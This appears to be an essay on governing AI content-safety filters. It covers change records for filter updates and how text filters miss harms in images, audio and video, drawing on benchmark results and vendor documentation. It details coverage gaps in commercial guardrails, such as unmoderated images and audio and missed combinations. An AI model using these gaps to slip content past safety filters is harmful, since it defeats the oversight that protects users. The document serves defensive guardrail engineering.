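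The laboratories' own frameworks mostly set safeguards for whole models. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Mythos 5 because it judged that the new model fell short of the next risk tier in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2025 edition of that policy also allowed reduced safeguards for trusted users if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required a governance body to review material updates to a safety case, the company's argument that a model is safe enough to deploy. These rules could catch a major weakening of a filter, but none sets a false positive limit for a particular product or specifies who must approve an ordinary retraining.

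A company can leave much about approval decisions to internal practice. Anthropic's account of its August biology update, for example, describes the steps of the work but doesn't identify who approved the release or what result would have stopped it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more precise model for software that changes often. A medical device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. A change outside the plan may still need a new submission.

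A guardrail operator could copy this internally. Its safety staff might approve a year of monthly retraining on new attacks, provided that the written policy stays the same, no product exceeds its agreed error limits, and recall on a fixed attack set doesn't fall. Each retraining would need only a quick check if it met all these conditions, and a full review otherwise.

The comparison with medical devices is limited because a device has a stated purpose, while a shared filter may serve a bank, a school and a clinic, and its attackers keep changing their methods. The operator can still limit in advance how much its responses to future attacks may change each product, even though it can't describe those attacks yet.

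| Rule | Is it binding? | Does it reach an individual filter update? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, CM-3 | On US federal agencies, for systems of moderate or high impact | Yes, if the organisation lists filter updates as controlled changes |
| EU code, safety chapter | Voluntary, but tied to binding duties in the AI Act | Only if the update materially undermines the case that risks are acceptable |
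| California's SB 53 | On large frontier developers | Rarely, unless the update conflicts with the published framework |
| Laboratory frameworks | Company policy, but SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish | Mostly only major changes |
| FDA change control plans | On device makers that use one | Only if the filter is part of a medical device |

### What to put in a change record

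Most filter updates therefore depend on the operator's own records. A usable record should let somebody who had no part in the change understand it, find the affected products and decide whether to reverse it. For an imaginary update that reduces false alarms about medicines, it might contain the following:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact versions | Guardrail 2.3 to 2.4; backbone model unchanged |
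| Parts edited | Training data and classifier weights; same threshold, rules and actions |
| Reason | Clinic reported blocked questions about insulin |
| Policy or accuracy | Accuracy only; reviewers labelled all flips under the existing policy |
| People | Names of the author, the approver and the person on call |
| Results for each product | Clinic: false positives down from 0.60% to 0.25%, 2 regressions in 12,000 harmless prompts. Tutoring app: inconclusive, only 400 prompts |
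| Exceptions affected | Hospital research account; tested separately |
| Rollout and stop conditions | 1% of each product's traffic for three days; stop if any product exceeds its limit |
| Reversal | Version 2.3 is safe to restore until the operator next changes the backbone |
| Notice | Sent to product owners on March 3 |
| Outcome | Full release on March 20; one complaint, from the bank |

The release system should fill in the versions, times and names automatically and refuse to deploy a change that has no approver. People have to write the reason and the judgement about policy, and should do so before the release, while they can still change their minds. In an emergency, a one-line reason and a second person's approval are enough, and the author can complete the rest the next day.

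## Why text filters fall short for images, audio and video

Suppose the clinic in that change record now wants to accept spoken questions and photographs of rashes. The operator already has a text filter with tuned thresholds and thousands of test prompts, so the easiest plan is to turn the new content into text. A speech recogniser transcribes each recording, a captioning model describes each photograph, and the existing filter checks the resulting text.

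The plan assumes that the conversion keeps everything relevant to safety and that the filter can judge each part of a message separately. If the product also generates pictures, sound or video, it also assumes that checking the prompt is enough to judge the output. These assumptions hold for many requests, but not all.

### What a transcript or caption loses

Transcription works well when all of the harm is in the words. If a caller asks for help committing fraud or reads out somebody's card number, the transcript contains everything the filter needs. A product that reads written answers aloud doesn't need to transcribe them, because the operator can check the text of each answer before the software speaks it.

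*OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a guardrail for text, images, audio and video, and tests it on a standard set of prompts in both written form and computer-generated speech. The larger version of the guardrail classified 89.2% of the spoken prompts correctly, compared with 92.4% of the written ones. Although OmniGuard processes audio directly, the result suggests that speech adds little difficulty when the harm is in the words.

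A transcript loses the tone of voice, so a filter can't tell whether "I know where you live" comes from a friend offering a lift or someone making a threat. It also loses the speaker's identity, including whether the speaker is a child or a generated voice imitating a real person. Gunshots, screams and crying may disappear too. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents another guardrail for all four media, makes the same objection to transcribing speech before moderating it.

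OpenAI designed the protections for its current voice models to match those for its text models and added some specifically for voice, according to its *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026). The system checks both sides of the conversation as it unfolds. If it detects potentially unsafe content, it can steer or interrupt the answer, play a spoken safety message or show sources of support as text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the conversation. The card doesn't specify whether the checks use a transcript, the audio or both. But the company's testers also examined childlike voices, speaker identification and distorted audio, which a transcript wouldn't properly represent.

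Safeguards against harmful speech don't necessarily cover other sounds. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o disclosed that the model's protections against erotic and violent speech did not cover non-verbal vocal sounds or sound effects.

Captions lose even more, because a captioning model describes only part of what an image shows. "A man holds a sign at a rally" leaves out the words on the sign. A longer caption might include them, but nobody can predict every detail that a future policy will forbid. If a central team adds an extremist symbol to its policy, a text filter still won't catch photographs of the symbol that are captioned "a red flag with a pattern".

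The meaning of a video also depends on the order of its frames. One frame might show a man carrying a television out of a house, and another might show the same man beside an empty van. He may be a thief or a removal man, depending on what came before and after. A filter that reads a separate caption for each frame may miss the difference.

The converter that turns media into text is part of the guardrail. If an updated speech recogniser writes "fifty milligrams" where the old one wrote "fifteen", the filter's input changes even though nobody has edited the filter. Replacing a backbone model creates the same problem, so the operator should include the converter's version in the change record and rerun the tests after every converter update.

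### Harmless parts, harmful together

A text filter and an image filter could each correctly approve their part of a message and still miss what the parts mean together. A photograph of a pig and the words "Happy birthday, Sarah" are each harmless, but together they can be an insult. In a more serious example from Zhu, Wen and colleagues, the sentence "I want to fly" with a picture of a person on a rooftop may suggest suicidal intent.

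Separate checks can also block harmless messages. An image filter might flag a photo of a wound as gore, even though the accompanying question, "Is this infected?", makes clear that the patient wants medical advice.

An operator can reduce the problem by giving the text filter the caption and the user's words together. "A person stands on the edge of a rooftop" followed by "I want to fly" is fairly easy to interpret. This only works if the caption keeps the relevant detail, in this case the rooftop.

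Guardrails that check an image and its text together also miss a lot of harmful content. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a large test of guardrails, includes 150 items in which harmless text and a harmless image become harmful in combination. The 15 systems tested caught only 39% of these on average. The best, the larger version of GuardReasoner-Omni, caught 73%. The larger version of OmniGuard caught 8%, even though its developers use the rooftop example to explain why guardrails should judge combinations.

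### An ordinary prompt, an unsafe picture

A prompt specifies only a small part of a picture, and the generator fills in the rest. Somebody who asks for "a busy street in Berlin in 1938" may get a street full of Nazi flags, which might be unsuitable for a children's education product. "Friends relaxing on a beach" may produce nudity. Nothing in either prompt justifies blocking it, and a text filter strict enough to block both would also block many prompts that produce acceptable pictures.

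The prompt is even less informative when the user uploads a photograph. In the Grok case, the harm depended on whether the photograph showed a real person, which might not be clear from the prompt alone.

Even a provider that checks generated images may not check them for everything. On Azure, Microsoft filters both prompts and generated images for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, but its default check for depictions of public figures covers only prompts. If an ordinary request for "a president giving a speech" produces a recognisable politician, that check won't apply to the image.

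With Sora 2, a video generator released in September 2025, OpenAI checked the output as well. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists the video frames themselves among the things its safety models examined, along with transcripts of the audio and written descriptions of the scene.

To test the output check, OpenAI collected thousands of adversarial prompts and ran them through a version of the video model trained only to be helpful. Across six categories, the check caught 95.1% to 99.7% of unsafe videos and wrongly blocked 0.9% to 5.4% of harmless ones. Both rates were highest for self-harm. Ordinary requests would probably cause fewer false alarms than these difficult ones. OpenAI didn't publish separate results for frames, transcripts and descriptions, so it is unclear how much the text versions contributed.

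### One filter name, different coverage

On Azure, whether "content safety" protects a model depends on the model's type, though a company that turns it on may reasonably think it has protected every model it uses. The table combines Microsoft's account of its defaults with Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*. Both describe the older version of its portal.

| Type of model | Default content filtering |
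|---|---|
| Text models | Prompts and answers, from medium severity upwards |
| OpenAI image generators | Prompts and images, from low severity upwards |
| Two Llama 3.2 vision models | Text only; images pass without moderation |
| Audio models such as Whisper | None |
| Embedding and time series models on serverless endpoints | Not available |

The image filter's lower threshold blocks mild content that the text filter allows, so a company that tested its policy only on text would underestimate how many pictures the filter blocks. With Whisper, which turns speech into text, some content is not checked at all by Azure's default filter. The text filter will normally check a transcript if the product sends it to a text model, but not if the product only displays it.

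Amazon's image filter has different gaps. According to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*, the text option is on by default, but the customer has to turn on the image option. The filter covers still images in two file formats and doesn't support images with embedded video. In four regions it covers six categories of harm. In the other regions AWS lists, it is a preview that leaves out two of those categories, misconduct and prompt attacks. Two branches of the same company could therefore use the same settings in different regions and get different protection for images.

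In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025), AWS promised to help customers "block up to 88% of harmful multi modal content". It repeated the figure in April 2026, when it introduced company-wide enforcement. "Multimodal" here means text and images, so the figure doesn't cover audio or video. It is also a maximum, and neither announcement describes the test content, the filter strength or the false positive rate.

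The announcements also combine the results for images and text, but a customer who wants to moderate photographs needs the image results. If four fifths of the harmful test items were text, a filter that blocked 95% of the text and only 60% of the images would still block 88% overall.

Enterprise AI World's *AWS Introduces New Policy Guardrails for Safeguarding GenAI* reported the figure as "up to 88% accuracy", which is a different measure. Accuracy also counts correct decisions on harmless items, so a filter that blocks nothing can score well. Zhu, Wen and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guardrail designed for conversations about images, on images alone. It labelled every image safe and still averaged 64% accuracy.

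### What fifteen systems did on the same test

Omni-UBench gives more detail than vendors' announcements. It contains 183,977 samples from 37 datasets, covering text, images, audio, video and combinations of them. Wang and colleagues used parts of it to compare seven general models with eight dedicated guardrails, three of which they trained themselves.

To check whether the systems reacted to the content at all, Wang and colleagues replaced harmful inputs with meaningless ones of the same size: repeated placeholder words, blank images, silent recordings and blank videos. A guardrail should call all of these safe. On average, the systems flagged 17% of the text, 26% of the images, 23% of the audio and 8% of the video. Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiMo-V2.5, a large model from Xiaomi, flagged almost none, while the small model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged at least 99% of the inputs in every format except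 video. Its high detection rates on harmful images and audio are therefore almost no evidence that it recognised the harm.

Another test looked for false alarms triggered by wording. Wang and colleagues took harmless images, recordings and videos and replaced the original questions with instructions that often appear in attacks on multimodal models. Many of these instructions are ordinary in themselves, such as "Answer the question in the audio". Since the media stayed the same, the difference shows how much the wording influenced each system:

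| Harmless items flagged | Images, original question | Images, new wording | Videos, original question | Videos, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 37% | 14% | 59% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 1% | 25% | 2% | 13% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 3% | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 21% | 74% | 47% | 29% |

Most of these rates are far too high for a production filter, and the few exceptions, in the first and third columns, would still be high. The instructions in the new wording were also paired with media at random, so real users would probably send fewer requests like these. But an app for describing photographs might add a similar instruction to every request. Its users could then get many more false alarms than users of another app who send the same photographs.

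The systems performed worst on video. The table shows the share of harmful items they caught when they received a video alone and when they also received text or sound.

| Harmful items caught | Video alone | Video and text | Video, text and audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 65% | 79% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 96% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 26% | 53% | 87% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 8% | 73% | 98% |
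| Average of all systems that accept video | 42% | 76% | 93% |

The 65% was the best credible result for video alone. Two systems caught at least 98%, but they also flagged about half of the blank videos. The figures for the two dedicated guardrails come from the paper's results table because the text swaps them.

The improvement from left to right suggests these systems depend heavily on words. If so, a product that moderates silent clips needs much more caution than one that moderates recorded lectures. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the harm may be in a different part of the message in each column.

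### Why the developers reported better results

The developers of both guardrails reported much stronger results on video. They used F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Zhu, Wen and colleagues reported an F1 of 90.9% for OmniGuard-7B on the SafeWatch dataset. They reported an F1 of 92.3% for the smaller version, but that can't be right if they used the standard formula, because that model's reported accuracy of 82.0% would limit F1 to about 90.1%. Zhu, Liu and colleagues reported scores from 57.9% to 95.9% for GuardReasoner-Omni-7B on five video datasets.

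Wang and colleagues' own tests on SafeWatch gave similar results, with an F1 of 85% for OmniGuard-7B and 97% for GuardReasoner-Omni-7B, so the outside test mostly doesn't contradict the developers' figures. The large gap appears when the same guardrails are tested on different videos.

SafeWatch seems easy to score well on. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B reached 90% on it, even though it flagged half of the blank videos and 44% of harmless videos with ordinary questions. When most test items are harmful, a system can get a high F1 by flagging nearly everything. For example, if 80% of the items are harmful, flagging every item gives an F1 of 89%.

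Training data also explains part of the gap. GuardReasoner-Omni's training data included material from SafeWatch and from three of the five video datasets its developers tested it on. A guardrail can learn the style of a dataset, such as its camera angles or typical incidents, without learning to recognise the same harm elsewhere. But training data can't explain the whole gap, because OmniGuard did well on SafeWatch without training on it, and GuardReasoner-Omni scored lowest on a dataset that did contribute to its training.

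The outside test may also understate how well the dedicated guardrails work. Wang and colleagues gave every system the same instructions, which may not match the policy or format that a guardrail was trained on. The guardrails did worst on videos from a dataset that they group with their adversarial tests, so ordinary harmful clips may be easier. Some of the benchmark's labels are also doubtful. Where a dataset lacked usable labels, language models sometimes labelled its items from captions or transcripts, which can leave out the same details that a text filter misses. People corrected the labels on which the models disagreed, but the models could agree on a wrong label if the text they were given omitted the relevant detail.

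An operator choosing a video filter therefore shouldn't rely on either set of results. A test on clips from its own products would be smaller, but it would measure how well the filter works on those products.

### Releasing changes separately for each medium

Wang and colleagues' work includes an unintended example of why one release decision for all media is risky. They trained a general model, MiniCPM-o-4.5, to act as a guardrail, using examples of text, images and audio but no video. These are some of the results before and after:

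| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful spoken requests caught | 76% | 98% |
| Harmful pictures with harmless text caught | 23% | 54% |
| Harmful videos without text caught | 15% | 51% |
| Harmless videos with ordinary questions flagged | 1% | 2% |
| Harmless videos with attack-like wording flagged | 12% | 74% |
| Silent recordings flagged | 0% | 96% |

Someone who looked only at the first four rows would probably approve the update, but the result in the last row could make a voice assistant unusable, because its microphone often picks up silence. The training also changed how the model treated video, although it included no videos, so an operator needs to test every medium, even those the team didn't intend to change.

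Each medium also needs its own threshold. Suppose an image filter has a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the operator uses it on video by checking 16 frames and blocking the clip if any frame is flagged. Zhu, Liu and colleagues combined frames this way to test image guardrails on video. If errors on different frames were independent, the false positive rate for a whole clip would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%

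Frames from the same clip look alike, so the filter's errors on them will tend to coincide, and the false positive rate per clip will be somewhere between 0.1% and 1.6%. To guarantee at most 0.1% per clip, the operator would need a rate of about 0.006% per frame, which would also make the filter miss more harmful content.

The policy itself may differ between media. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*, OpenAI set tighter rules for video than for images because video adds realism, motion and sound. Amazon's filter makes such distinctions harder because a customer who selects both text and images for a category has to use the same strength for both. The customer could create separate guardrails for text and images, but would then have to maintain both.

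Test sets for speech should include real recordings, because scripts read aloud are a poor substitute. OmniGuard-7B's F1 was 87.8% on prompts read aloud by a machine but 43.7% on MuTox, a collection of real speech. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B scored 45.4% on MuTox, and both models had trained on other recordings from that collection. Part of the difference between OmniGuard-7B's two scores may come from how much harmful speech each test contains, since F1 tends to be lower when harm is rare, but both models' MuTox scores are still poor.

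OpenAI tested GPT-Live on both synthetic speech and recordings from real users. On synthetic recordings about emotional reliance, where users come to depend too much on the AI, the main model scored 0.91, up from 0.72 for its predecessor. On difficult recordings from real users, it scored 0.82, down from 0.88. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and these scores measure the model's answers, not a separate filter. But a team with only the synthetic recordings would have reported a clear improvement and missed the possible decline with real users.

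Blank images and silent recordings are useful additions to the release tests because they need no labelling and quickly reveal a filter that reacts to the presence of a file instead of its contents. The operator can also reuse the same harmless photograph or recording while varying the accompanying question and any standing instructions that the product adds.

When an operator compares two versions of a filter on video, reviewers can start with the clips on which the versions disagree and then sample the rest. Watching 15,700 one-minute clips would take more than 260 hours, but if the versions disagree on 0.2% of them, reviewers would have only about 31 to watch first.

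With four media there are 15 possible combinations, counting each medium alone. An operator needs to test only those that its products accept, and it can find out which these are from a coverage table for each product. The clinic's assistant might have one like this:

| Content | Check | Examples used to set the threshold | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed questions | Text classifier | Patients' messages | Few messages in languages other than English |
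| Photographs | Image classifier | Photographs of rashes and wounds | Fine detail |
| Photograph with a question | Model that reads both | Pairs sent by patients | Few harmful examples |
| Spoken questions | Text classifier on a transcript | Recorded calls | Tone, speaker's age and background sounds |
| Spoken answers | Text classifier before the software reads them aloud | Written answers | Tone of the generated voice |
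| Video | None | None | The product rejects video uploads |

The table should describe the live settings, not the ones the provider advertises. If a product's owner wants to start accepting video, the last row shows that the existing guardrail doesn't cover it. The product should reject content that its filter can't read, or the owner should explicitly accept the risk. Otherwise, the product may let that content through unchecked, with no outage or error message to alert staff.

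An operator can use these rows to decide separately whether to release an update for each type of input. If the update improves the text filter but causes false alarms on silent recordings, the operator can send text to the new version and keep audio on the old one. For the photograph and its question, the operator has to approve the combination as well as the two parts, because an update can improve both the image and text filters and still miss more messages like the rooftop example.

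### One model for everything or several filters

A single model that handles all media can judge a picture, a voice and a sentence together. It may also apply what it learns in one medium to another. When Zhu, Wen and colleagues left one medium out of OmniGuard's training, its average F1 on the missing medium was 79.4%, compared with 81.8% when they included it. Covering more media also doesn't necessarily make a model much worse on text. The smaller version of GuardReasoner-Omni averaged an F1 of 83.8% on text prompts, compared with 84.3% for the best text-only guardrail in the comparison.

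Specialised filters can still be more accurate in their own area. SafeWatch, a video guardrail that shares its name with the dataset, was more accurate than GuardReasoner-Omni-7B on two of three video datasets. On one of these, which contains genuine and debunked user videos, SafeWatch was correct 79.8% of the time and GuardReasoner-Omni-7B 57.4%. Specialised filters can also be quicker. GuardReasoner-Omni generates about 177 tokens of reasoning and verdict for each decision, and the resulting delay may be acceptable for an uploaded photograph but is awkward in a live conversation.

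Using a single model for all media complicates change control mainly because every retraining can affect every medium. An operator with separate filters can update the image filter without changing the speech filter, but it has more versions to maintain, and a false alarm from any one filter can block a message.

Most shared guardrails should probably combine specialised filters with a joint model. The filters can handle severe, well-defined content in each medium, while the joint model examines messages whose meaning depends on several parts. For Sora 2, OpenAI similarly used dedicated classifiers for child sexual abuse material alongside a model that reasoned about the whole output. Products that accept only text don't need the joint model, but those that accept photographs with questions probably shouldn't launch without it.
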